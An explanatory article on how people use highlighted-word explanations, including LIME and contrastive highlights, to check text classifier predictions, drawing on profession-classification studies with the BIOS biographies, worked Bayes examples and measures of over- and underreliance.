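# How people use explanations to verify text classifier decisions

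## Text classifiers, highlighted words and what can be checked

A text classifier is a model that assigns a passage of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an email as spam or not spam, a film review as positive or negative, or a customer's message by the department that should answer it. Classifiers make mistakes, so many systems leave the final decision to a person, who sees an explanation next to the predicted class. The most common explanation highlights some of the words in the passage by colouring them, which marks them as having influenced the prediction. Researchers have developed many ways to choose these words and have tested whether the highlights help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

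Take an invented case, a classifier that predicts professions from short biographies. It receives this text:

> Dana Reed teaches biology at a high school in Ohio. She studied at the state university, where she published her research on mosses.

The classifier predicts "professor", with highlights on "university", "published" and "research". A careful reader can see without the highlights that the prediction is wrong, because the biography's first sentence describes a schoolteacher. The reader can also judge whether the three words are sensible grounds for the prediction, and they are, since professors' biographies often contain them. But the reader can't tell from the page whether those words produced the prediction, because that depends on how the classifier computes its output and how the explanation method picked the words.

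### How a linear classifier scores a text

The simplest classifiers ignore word order. A bag-of-words model reduces a passage to counts, where x_i is the number of times that word i of the vocabulary occurs. A linear classifier has, for each class c, a weight w_c,i for every word and a constant b_c called the bias. It adds them up into a score:

s_c = b_c + Σ_i w_c,i · x_i

The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Its weights come from training on texts whose classes are already known. The weights in the table below are invented, and any word of the biography that isn't in the table has a weight of zero.

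| | Teacher | Professor | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| teaches | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| school | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| university | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| published | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| research | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| **score** | **1.2** | **3.7** | **0.2** |

The classifier predicts "professor" because three words about Reed's student years outweigh "school". A bag of words cannot represent that the first sentence is about her current job and the second is about her past.

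To turn scores into probabilities, many classifiers use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here that gives 90% for professor, 7% for teacher and 3% for physician. The 90% reflects the distance between the scores. It is a fair estimate of the chance of being right only if about nine in ten predictions at that level are correct, which has to be tested. A linear support vector machine, another common type of classifier, also picks the highest score but has no softmax step.

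Because each class has its own weights, one feature can be evidence for several classes at once. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example in which an exclamation mark in a review has a weight of 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral". The mark is strong evidence that the review is not neutral, but very weak evidence of whether it is positive or negative.

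### Where highlights come from

A linear model's weights can determine which words to highlight. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) used a support vector machine to predict professions from the online biographies in the BIOS dataset, and coloured the ten words with the largest absolute coefficients.

A neural network has no such table of word weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a method for this situation called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the classifier's outputs.

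1. Make a large number of copies of the passage, each with a random selection of words deleted. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies when they timed the method.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question. With the weights above, the biography without "research" scores 63% for professor instead of 90%. Without both "research" and "university" the figure is 33%, and without "school" it rises to 96%.
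3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a copy with one word missing counts for more than a copy with three words left. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of each word. The fit minimises the weighted squared error and may use no more than K words.
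5. Colour those K words, with one colour for positive coefficients and another for negative ones.

The coefficients are estimates from a random sample, so a second run on the same text can produce somewhat different ones. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because distant copies carry little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) listed the sampling among several sources of uncertainty in which words the method marks as important. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that no linear model describes the classifier's output well if it is highly nonlinear even among close copies of the passage, a problem that more samples cannot fix.

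In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) sorts the alternatives into families. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace one word at a time and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers representing each word. Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. Some researchers read off attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to mix information from different words. Relevance propagation, which Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) cover in their review *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, starts from the output and passes shares of it back through the network until every input word has one.

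All of these are feature-based explanations, which score the influence of each input feature, here a word. An example-based explanation instead shows similar past texts, often with their true classes and the model's predictions for them. A rule-based explanation states a condition under which the model gives the same output, for instance that a review contains both "not" and "bad". Language models can also write their explanations in sentences. Cesarini and colleagues compared feature scores with rules on text classifiers and found that feature scores matched the model's behaviour more closely. Their participants found explanations of a whole model more satisfying and trustworthy than explanations of single predictions, but less practical.

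### Three questions for an explanation

People may consult an explanation to judge whether a particular label is right, to predict what the model will output on a given text, or to decide whether the model is fit for use at all. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another.

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish the true label from the model's output using two functions, f, which maps each text to its true class, and g, which is the model. An error is any text for which f and g differ. Judging whether "professor" is right requires knowledge of f, while predicting the model's output, a test known as simulation, requires knowledge of g. Highlighting methods compute their scores from g alone, so a reader can use the highlights to identify an error only by adding knowledge of the task, such as the fact that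 high school teachers are not usually professors. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about what people already know, explanations drawn from the model can improve people's understanding of the model but not of its errors.

In Dana Reed's biography, the highlights on "research", "university" and "published" are exactly accurate, because a linear model computes its label from those word weights, but the label is still wrong. Sun separates three qualities that are easy to confuse here: faithfulness (the explanation matches the model's computation), plausibility (it makes sense to a reader) and utility (it helps the reader reach a goal). The three highlights are faithful and plausible, but they are of little use to somebody trying to catch the error, because the words that show the label is wrong, "high school", are not highlighted.

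Whether a model is fit for use depends on how well it will label future texts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A person who checked the classifier's labels one at a time would have correctly accepted nearly all of them, but the model was still unfit for use because this pattern would not hold for texts from anywhere else.

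The number of classes matters too, because knowing that a prediction is wrong reveals the right answer only when there are two classes. With five professions, rejecting "professor" still leaves four candidates.

### Counting good and bad acceptances

Most of the experiments concern the first question, whether the label is right. Participants see a text, a prediction and sometimes an explanation, and then accept or reject the prediction. As a hypothetical example, suppose one person reviews 100 predictions in a two-class task, and the model is right on 80 of them.

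| | Model right (80) | Model wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | 68 | 13 (overreliance) |
| Person disagrees | 12 (underreliance) | 7 |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Liu and colleagues call these overtrust and undertrust. The rates of each depend on the denominator a study uses. The 13 wrong acceptances are 13% of all decisions but 65% of the model's errors, and the second figure is a much better measure of how well the person catches mistakes.

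The person and the model together were right 68 + 7 = 75 times. If the same person scores 70% without the model, the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, which scores 80%. Complementary performance means beating both, which here would take at least 81 correct decisions. According to Liu and colleagues, studies of difficult prediction tasks up to 2021 usually found the in-between result.

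A high rate of agreement proves little by itself. Someone who accepted all 100 predictions without reading them would score 80%, more than the careful reader in the table, but catch none of the errors. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object to studies that report only how often people follow a model. They also object to using questionnaires about trust as a substitute, because trust is an attitude rather than a behavior, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they distrust. They prefer the notion of appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Agreement also doesn't show that the advice had any effect, since the person might have chosen the same class unaided. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which participants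 decide in more than one step, typically before and after seeing the advice, so that researchers can observe what the advice changed.

### Who decides what the right label is

In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In emulation tasks, human judgement defines the correct answer, and the model's job is to reproduce it. For example, a review is positive if competent readers take it as positive. In discovery tasks, the answer comes from facts outside the text. Whether a hotel review is fake depends on whether its writer stayed at the hotel, whatever readers think. Lai and colleagues cite studies in which unaided participants scored close to random guessing at detecting fake reviews.

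Someone checking the sentiment of a review can read it, form an opinion and compare the highlighted words with that opinion, but someone checking whether a review is fake has hardly any opinion to compare them with. If the explanation highlights "my husband", the phrase may reflect a real habit of people who invent reviews or an accident of the training data, and the reader has no good way of telling which.

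There is no sharp line between emulation tasks, where human judgment sets the correct label, and tasks where an outside fact sets it. Liu and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the writer of a review determines its sentiment, but researchers treat the task as emulation because readers are good at it. They also note that English reviews may be hard for non-native speakers. Biographies fall somewhere in between, because a person's profession is an outside fact but the text usually reveals it. Emulation tasks also have a problem with measuring accuracy, since human accuracy is perfect by definition if people set the standard. Improving a participant's accuracy then means getting one reader to agree with the majority of a few annotators.

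### The models in the studies and the models of 2026

Lai and colleagues found that more experiments had used shallow models, such as linear classifiers and decision trees, than deep neural networks. In other experiments, researchers used no model and wrote the predictions and explanations themselves. Liu and colleagues chose linear models partly because they are easier to explain, and partly because earlier work had found that people performed better with explanations from simple models. This choice keeps experiments clean, but it also means that many of the errors participants saw came from counting words, like the one about Dana Reed. Models that process whole sentences make fewer of these errors.

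By 2026, developers can use encoders, large language models or decision models to classify text. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) traces the development from encoders, which are neural networks that developers fine-tune on labelled examples, to large language models, which classify from a written instruction. Decision models are the newest of the three. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the first one, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, as a language model that takes in text and returns numbers instead of text. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 37 datasets without training it for any of them. It reached 96.5% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, but only 58.5% on a six-way emotion task with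 noisy labels.

Classifiers trained for a single task are still in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders give steadier predictions and have lower computing costs than prompted language models. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the models from 24 published papers with Jev. Given only an instruction, Jev equalled or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets. Fine-tuning remained the most accurate option. Where Jev did worse, the most common cause was a labelling convention that was not clear from the class name. In one dataset, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, but Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning. A person checking those predictions by the ordinary meaning of the words would probably make the same mistake.

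The newer systems also change which explanations a reader can get. A decision model returns probabilities without reasons, and a customer who uses it over the internet cannot inspect its weights or gradients. LIME still works because it needs only the model's outputs, but it requires several thousand requests for each text. A prompted language model will give a reason when asked, though Jurafsky and Martin caution that such models may be unable to explain why they chose a class.

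## Searching for words that separate similar classes

People choosing between two similar professions often look for a word that fits one and not the other. Liu and colleagues noticed this when they asked students to think aloud about biographies from the BIOS dataset. They then ran a much larger experiment to measure how accurately people decide with and without highlights. How much a single word helps depends on which professions people are choosing between.

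### Five professions that a classifier confuses

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built the dataset for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in automated recruiting. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. Their made-up example begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The search produced 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. The job title became the label, and the classifier received only the text after the first sentence. In the example, it would have to infer "nurse" from Lee's degree and her experience with weight loss surgery and patient support. The median biography has 72 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

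The label therefore depends on how a biography introduces its subject. A surgeon who also teaches at a medical school is labeled a surgeon if her biography opens by calling her a surgeon and a professor if it opens by calling her a professor, even if the rest is identical. Some of the model's errors presumably involve such biographies, and no reader could reliably catch them.

Choosing among 28 occupations is hard for a person, so Liu and colleagues cut the list to five. They trained a classifier on all the biographies and tabulated its mistakes in a confusion matrix, which counts how often texts of each true class receive each predicted class. From this they built a network linking occupations by how often the classifier confuses them. They then built maximum spanning trees, which connect points by the strongest links available without forming loops, with four, five and six occupations.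 They settled on psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor, which together have 205,360 biographies.

A tree connecting five professions has only four links, so each profession has at least one other that the classifier tends to confuse with it, but some pairs, perhaps surgeon and teacher, may be easy to tell apart. Selecting professions this way still makes the task harder than selecting them at random. If the choices were dentist, rapper and architect, almost any sentence of a biography would give the answer, and people wouldn't need to search for specific words.

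### What participants looked for

For their pilot study, Liu and colleagues used mailing lists at the University of Colorado Boulder to recruit 15 undergraduate and graduate students, some of whom had a background in machine learning. Each joined a video call and thought aloud while predicting professions. In a separate task, they used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Sessions typically lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and two researchers reviewed the transcripts for common themes.

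With the biographies, most participants looked for keywords that distinguish similar professions. Professors and teachers both teach, so participants looked for words like "phd" to tell them apart, and for words like "surgery" and "practice" to tell surgeons from physicians. In the defendant task, which had no text to search, most participants concentrated on a few of the seven facts, such as an earlier failure to appear in court. Participants were also more confident about the biographies. They felt the text contained enough to identify a profession, and they understood the model's explanations better.

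Liu and colleagues write that people looked for "(highlighted) keywords", with brackets that make it unclear how often the model had already highlighted the word. A reader who searches only the highlighted words will miss "high school" in Dana Reed's biography. Some readers look further. In later think-aloud sessions on the same five professions, reported by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, one participant rejected "professor" because of the word "adjunct", which the model had not picked out.

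The evidence for the keyword strategy is an observation from a small pilot. Liu and colleagues report that "most participants" used it. They do not say on how many biographies, and they did not measure how often it led to the right answer.

### The steps of the search

The strategy seems to have four steps, although the pilot did not test them separately:

1. Narrow the choice to two classes. The model's prediction usually supplies one of them, and the reader's first impression supplies the other.
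2. Recall a word that is common in one class and rare in the other, or notice such a word in the text.
3. Look for the word.
4. Choose the class that its presence or absence favours.

The model predicts "professor" for Dana Reed, but the first sentence suggests "teacher". The reader may look for "PhD", not find it, then notice "high school" and reject the prediction.

The second step depends on the reader knowing a distinguishing word, and some professions have few. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) collected evidence on this from 100 BIOS biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Three annotators read each biography with its correct label and marked the words that explained the label. The question was either why the text described the person as, for example, a surgeon, or why it described them as a surgeon rather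 than a physician.

Annotators marked eight words on average for the plain question and four for the comparison. In the biography of a surgeon who had trained in facial plastic surgery and in head and neck surgery, they marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" only when the question named no alternative. A medical degree is good evidence that someone is a surgeon, but it doesn't help distinguish a surgeon from a physician, who has one too. Annotators who answered different questions agreed about as well as those who answered the same one, so people seem mostly to have been more selective in the comparison rather than choosing different words. Eberle and colleagues caution that their annotators were justifying a label they already knew, which may differ from how people reach a decision.

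Some professions had more reliable keywords than others. Every surgeon's biography in the sample contained "surgery" and every dentist's contained "dental", and annotators marked these words each time. Only half of the physicians' biographies contained "medical" or "medicine", and annotators marked those words in just 60–70% of cases. "Nursing" appeared in 59% of the nurses' biographies. Agreement between annotators was highest for dentists and lowest for physicians. The best model also did better on dentists than on physicians, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 and 0.80. Checking predictions by keyword is therefore difficult for physicians, the profession where the model does worst, because their biographies often lack keywords.

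People do not always start by looking for particular words, either. In *How learners produce data from text in classifying clickbait*, Horton, Chao and colleagues (2023) interviewed six pairs of undergraduates who were sorting headlines into news and clickbait (headlines written mainly to get a click). When the students explained their first five labels, they mostly talked about what a headline was for and how it struck them. They said clickbait tried to "pique your curiosity" or seemed "gimmicky". One student noticed that it "used certain words", but she described the impression the words made on her instead of listing them.

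The students then wrote instructions for new employees, using 20 more headlines, and came up with many more specific words. They noted that clickbait used "you", "your", "this" and "every" and often began with a number, while news named countries. In the last task, they wrote rules that a computer could apply, including word lists with entries such as "cute", "really" and "Hogwarts". The students had judged headlines first and came up with most of the keywords when they had to write rules for someone else or a computer. Horton and colleagues analysed how students came up with these features but did not analyse how well the features sorted new headlines.

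Unlike the students, a person checking a classifier's prediction has a prediction to test and highlighted words, which suggest keywords before the person has formed any impression of the text. Keywords are also quick to use. *KeySI* (2026) describes a tool that lets people steer how a model represents documents by sorting keywords into groups. In a small user study, participants said that keywords let them make judgements quickly without opening many documents. They often seemed to rely on keyword-like cues even when the procedure had them work document by document.

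### What the word "PhD" can settle

Suppose that "PhD" occurs in 40% of professors' biographies and 2% of teachers' (both figures are invented). The reader has narrowed the choice to these two professions and considers them equally likely. If the biography contains "PhD", Bayes' rule gives:

P(professor | "PhD") = (0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 95%

If the word is missing, the probability is:

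P(professor | no "PhD") = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 38%

A biography that contains "PhD" is almost certainly a professor's, but one without it still has a better than one in three chance of being a professor's, because 60% of professors' biographies don't contain the word. A reader who always answered "professor" when the word was there and "teacher" when it wasn't would be right about 98% of the teachers but only 40% of the professors, or 69% overall. Most of the mistakes would be about professors whose biographies don't mention the doctorate. One of the students in the clickbait interviews proposed a rule with the same weakness. The computer would have a list of places and treat any headline that matched none of them as potential clickbait, but many news headlines don't name a place.

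"Surgery", by contrast, is more informative when it is absent. If it occurs in every surgeon's biography, as it did in Eberle and colleagues' small sample, and in 15% of physicians' (an invented figure), then its absence rules out surgeon. Its presence makes the probability of surgeon 87%, which is good evidence but weaker than "PhD" is for professor. "Practice" probably doesn't help much in either case, since surgeons have practices too.

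Equal starting probabilities suit the experiment because Liu and colleagues balanced the professions in their test set, but *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) lists 76,748 professors and 10,531 teachers in the BIOS training data, about seven to one. With those proportions and the same word frequencies, a biography without "PhD" still has an 82% chance of belonging to a professor. Someone who had learned on a balanced set to treat the missing word as a sign of a teacher would reject many correct predictions.

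So far the reader has had only two professions to consider. The table adds the other three, again with invented figures.

| Profession | Biographies that contain "PhD" |
|---|---|
| Psychologist | 50% |
| Professor | 40% |
| Physician | 5% |
| Surgeon | 3% |
| Teacher | 2% |

The percentages add up to 100, so if all five professions are equally likely beforehand, each figure is also the probability that a biography containing "PhD" belongs to that profession. Professor is now at 40% instead of 95%, behind psychologist. Between those two alone, the probability of professor is 44%, which is close to even. A keyword separates only the classes the reader chose it to separate, so the reader needs a different word here, perhaps "therapy".

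This strategy can lead to overreliance when the reader doesn't consider the correct class. Suppose the model labels a psychologist's biography "professor". The reader wonders whether the person might be a teacher, finds "PhD", and accepts the prediction. The reader has correctly ruled out "teacher" but never considered "psychologist". A highlight on "PhD" would not necessarily reveal the error, because what it implies about psychologists depends on how the explanation method scores competing classes.

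When one word only weakly separates two classes, a reader can combine it with others. A missing "PhD" multiplies the odds of professor against teacher by 0.60/0.98, or 0.61. If "classroom" occurs in 3% of professors' biographies and 30% of teachers', finding it multiplies the odds by 0.1, and the probability of professor drops from 38% to 6%. This multiplication is valid only if the words occur independently within each profession, and often they don't. In Dana Reed's biography, "university", "published" and "research" all come from one sentence about her student years. A reader who counts them as three separate clues will overestimate the case for "professor", much as the invented classifier did.

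### The experiment with crowdworkers

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 1,296 people for the biographies and another 1,296 for each of two datasets about defendants. For each dataset, they randomly assigned people to six groups of 216. Those given biographies read a few for training, then predicted the professions of the people described in 20 more. The groups differed in the help they had at each stage.

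| Help during training | Help during the test |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Highlights | None |
| Highlights | Highlights |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Highlights |
| Interactive | Interactive |

"Highlights" here means the predicted profession plus the ten most important words in colour. In the interactive version, people could also delete any word to see how the prediction changed, choose how many words to colour, and look up the weight of every word in a table.

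The five groups that had help in training saw five biographies that the researchers had chosen to cover the model's important words. After each one, participants learned the true profession and took a short quiz, picking one word that supported the prediction and one that counted against it. For one biography with the prediction "teacher", the right answers were "she" and "mixed", which few people would think of as keywords for a profession.

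The model was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Half of each participant's test biographies were shorter than that, so the researchers could see what happens when texts differ from the training data. The figures below compare the model with the group that had no help. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Length of biography | People alone | Model alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
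| 281 characters or more | 63.5% | 84.1% | 20.6 points |
| Under 281 characters | 68.4% | 76.6% | 8.2 points |

The model's drop on short texts is probably somewhat larger than usual, because Liu and colleagues drew five random samples of test biographies and kept the one with the biggest difference. More surprisingly, people did better on the short texts. Perhaps short biographies contain fewer words that point to the wrong profession, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't record which words people looked for. The exit survey asked participants to name the most important features only in the defendant tasks. These figures therefore don't give a success rate for the keyword strategy.

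On the longer biographies, all three groups that had help during the test were significantly more accurate than all three that did not, and the results for short ones were nearly the same. People who had studied explanations beforehand but had to decide without them did worse than people who still had them. Every group scored below the model at both lengths. The teams came closer to the model on short texts, partly because the model was worse there and partly because people were more willing to agree with its correct predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives people more confidence in their own judgement, which leads them to overrule the model when it is right.

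People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent. Their agreement with the model was close to 20 percentage points higher when it was right, and in some groups the difference reached 30 to 40 points on short texts. But on the short biographies, the groups that saw predictions during the test agreed with wrong ones significantly more often than the groups that did not see them, who could agree only by making the same mistake independently.

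The researchers had expected the interactive version to reduce this overreliance, but it did not differ significantly from plain highlights in overreliance or accuracy. Participants also did not find it significantly more useful for biographies. Across the three tasks, people in the interactive groups took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. Observations from the pilot may help explain why they gained so little. Some participants hardly touched the controls, others played with them at length, and one understood how they worked but did not know what to do with them.

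Deleting words also tests only which words the model relied on, not whether its prediction is right. It cannot test the effect of a word the text lacks, such as "PhD".

Participants always saw the coloured words and the predicted label together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, comes closer to doing so. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions in any form made more wrong decisions than a control group that saw none. Written reasoning increased overreliance further, but highlighting within the text had no significant effect on it.

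## What a highlight says about the second most likely class

Someone deciding between "professor" and "teacher" needs to know which words in the biography favour one profession over the other. Many explanation methods compute their highlights from the predicted class alone, so they can highlight a word that is strong evidence for that class but even stronger evidence for the second most likely class.

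Take an invented biography that contains "students", "university" and "curriculum" once each, and a linear classifier without biases.

| Word | Professor | Teacher | Professor minus teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| students | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| university | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 |
| curriculum | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| **score** | **1.8** | **1.7** | **+0.1** |

The classifier narrowly predicts professor over teacher. An explanation that colours words by their weights for professor marks "students" most strongly and "curriculum" hardly at all. But the last column shows that "students" favours teacher, so a reader would be wrong to take it as the reason the classifier chose professor over teacher. Only "university" favours professor, and its 0.7 slightly outweighs the combined 0.6 that the other two words contribute towards teacher.

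Deleting "students" confirms this. The scores fall to 0.9 for professor and 0.6 for teacher, and the probability of professor rises from 52% to 57%. The word adds 0.9 to the professor score but makes professor less likely, because it adds more to the teacher score. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes this effect in models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, such as linear classifiers.

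The weights are also partly arbitrary. Suppose we add 1 to the weight of "curriculum" for both professions. The scores become 2.8 and 2.7, and the probabilities stay the same, as they would for any other text. The differences in the last column do not change either. But "curriculum" now has a professor weight of 1.1, which makes it the darkest word on the page. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses this argument against highlights based on a single class's score. Training often prevents such shifts, because a common penalty on large weights makes each word's weights average zero across the classes. Even then, a professor weight compares professor with the average class rather than with teacher.

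### Highlights that explain a probability

Other methods explain the probability of the predicted class instead of its score. LIME is usually one of them, since it fits its linear model to recorded probabilities. For a linear classifier with a softmax step, we can work out what such highlights measure. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives:

ln p_c = s_c − ln Σ_k exp(s_k)

A small increase in x_i, the count of word i, changes the first term at the rate w_c,i. It changes the second at the rate Σ_k p_k · w_k,i, because each class's score matters there in proportion to its probability. Multiplying the difference by p_c gives the derivative of the probability:

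∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · (w_c,i − Σ_k p_k · w_k,i)

So the highlight compares the word's weight for the predicted class with its average weight over all classes, with likely classes counting for more. Adding the same amount to every class's weight no longer makes a difference. Since the average includes the predicted class itself, it helps to separate that class from its rivals:

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · (1 − p_c) · (w_c,i − Σ_k≠c α_k · w_k,i), where α_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

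Here α_k is class k's share of the probability not assigned to the predicted class. The factor in front of the last bracket is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect which words stand out. Wang and Wang call the bracket the weighted contrast and extend the result to several methods for explaining neural networks. The formula is only approximate for LIME, because LIME deletes whole words, while the derivative describes the effect of a tiny change.

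If professor and teacher are the only classes, teacher has all of the remaining probability, and the bracket equals the last column of the table. With more classes, the bracket is still close to that column if teacher has nearly all of the remaining probability. Otherwise, the formula combines the rival classes according to their probabilities. Suppose psychologist is a third class, with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.0 for the three words and a bias of 0.8. Psychologist then ties with teacher at a score of 1.7. Professor has a probability of 36% and the other two have 32% each, so each rival counts for half.

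| Word | Professor against teacher | Professor against psychologist | Professor against both, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| students | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.20 |
| university | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.45 |
| curriculum | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.15 |

"Students" now counts as support for professor, because it favors professor over psychologist more strongly than it favors teacher over professor. This would again mislead a reader wondering whether the correct class is teacher.

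Even an unlikely third class can change the sign of a word's pooled value. In Dana Reed's case, the classifier gave professor 90%, teacher 7% and physician 3%, so physician has more than a quarter of the 10% not given to professor. "Teaches" favours teacher over professor by 0.3, but its pooled value is slightly positive, at 0.05, because the word strongly favours professor over physician.

Two simpler methods also account for the other classes. One subtracts their plain average, which weights them equally, so with 28 occupations teacher would count for only 1/27 of the average. The other subtracts only the second most likely class, which gives the right answer for that class but no information about the rest. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) found in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* that subtracting the plain average produced almost the same highlights as ignoring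 the other classes.

The experiments behind the weighted contrast used images. In one, Wang and Wang selected bird photographs for which the classifier gave its second choice a probability above 10%. They then blurred everything except the regions marked as supporting that second species. With ordinary highlights from GradCAM, a common method, the second species' share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 29% to 41%. With the weighted contrast, it rose to 78%. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test and got 46% and 76%, although they could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps. The contrast finds the regions that move the classifier from one species to another, but the experiment didn't involve any readers.

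### What a second colour leaves out

An interface can use a second colour for words that "support other professions", but which words get that colour depends on how it is calculated. If it is based on the sign of the professor weight, none of the three words in the first table gets it, because all three weights are positive, even though two of the words favour teacher over professor. If it is based on the pooled contrast, "curriculum" gets it. This is correct for teacher, but "curriculum" slightly favours professor over psychologist, so the colour is wrong for psychologist.

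The colour also doesn't identify the profession. A reader who suspects that the person is a teacher will probably take it to mean "supports teacher". People tend to interpret an explanation as a comparison even when it doesn't mention one, and the alternative they assume may differ from the one used in the calculation. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) gives this mismatch as one of the main reasons for naming the alternative.

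### Explanations that name the rival

A contrastive explanation shows why the model chose one class rather than a particular other one. For a linear classifier, it is the column of differences in the first table. The last layer of a neural classifier is usually linear too. The network turns the text into a vector h, and each class has a weight vector w_c that gives its score, w_c · h. The choice between predicted class c and rival r therefore depends only on one direction:

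u = w_c − w_r

The model scores c above r exactly when u · h is positive. Jacovi and colleagues project h onto u, which keeps only the part of h that affects the comparison between the two classes. To measure a word's importance, they mask it and record how far p_c / (p_c + p_r) falls. They can also remove a concept, such as gender, by deleting the directions in h that correlate with it.

They applied this to a RoBERTa model trained on 27 of the 28 BIOS professions. (They dropped "model" because its examples included a biography calling someone "a model vegetarian".) Removing gender had by far the largest effect, 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1, when the model had predicted "paralegal" and the alternative was "attorney". The next largest effect was 0.23, for professor against teacher. In the dataset, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The model was using gender to distinguish between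 two jobs whose biographies are otherwise similar.

Masking only names and pronouns had a smaller effect, perhaps because other words also carry information about gender. It reduced paralegal's share by 10.5 percentage points against attorney, 1.2 points against accountant and 0.02 points against composer. An ordinary highlight on "she" would show that the pronoun mattered, but not that it mattered mostly for ruling out attorney.

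The method can also change which phrase stands out in a wrong prediction. The model predicted "physician" for a biography labeled "surgeon", which described a top medicine student whose patient died during her internship. When the method compared physician with all other professions, the most important phrase was "top medicine", which, like a medical degree, does little to distinguish physicians from surgeons. When it compared physician with surgeon alone, the most important phrase was "patients died". That better explains the model's choice, but it would hardly help a reader check the label, since patients of both professions die.

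How much ordinary and contrastive highlights differ depends on the model and on how close the classes are. Eberle and colleagues compared them on biographies from five medical professions. The correlation between the two sets of word scores was about 0.9 for RoBERTa models and between 0.4 and 0.6 for T5 models. In two-class sentiment tasks it was above 0.99, as expected with only one possible rival class. For RoBERTa, the highlights differed more when the probabilities of the top two classes were close. Contrastive highlights therefore add most where the model is least certain and a reader has most reason to check. Eberle and colleagues also point out that a dentist and a psychologist are not very similar, and that tasks with hundreds of closely related classes could give different results.

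Users who cannot inspect a language model's weights can ask it for the smallest edit to a text that would change its answer, then submit the edited text to check whether the answer changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tried this with ten models on two tasks, including sentiment analysis. Larger models were much more likely to produce an edit that changed their answer.

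### Tests with readers

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, tested contrastive highlights on people, using the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 predicts "barking" as the next word after "Can you stop the dog from". Ordinary highlights usually fall on the last word, "from", which explains only why the next word ends in "-ing". The highlight moves to "dog" when it explains why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

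Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two easily confused words, and guessed which word GPT-2 gave the higher probability. They made 4,000 guesses, and GPT-2 itself was right in half of the cases. A student guessing at random would be correct 50% of the time.

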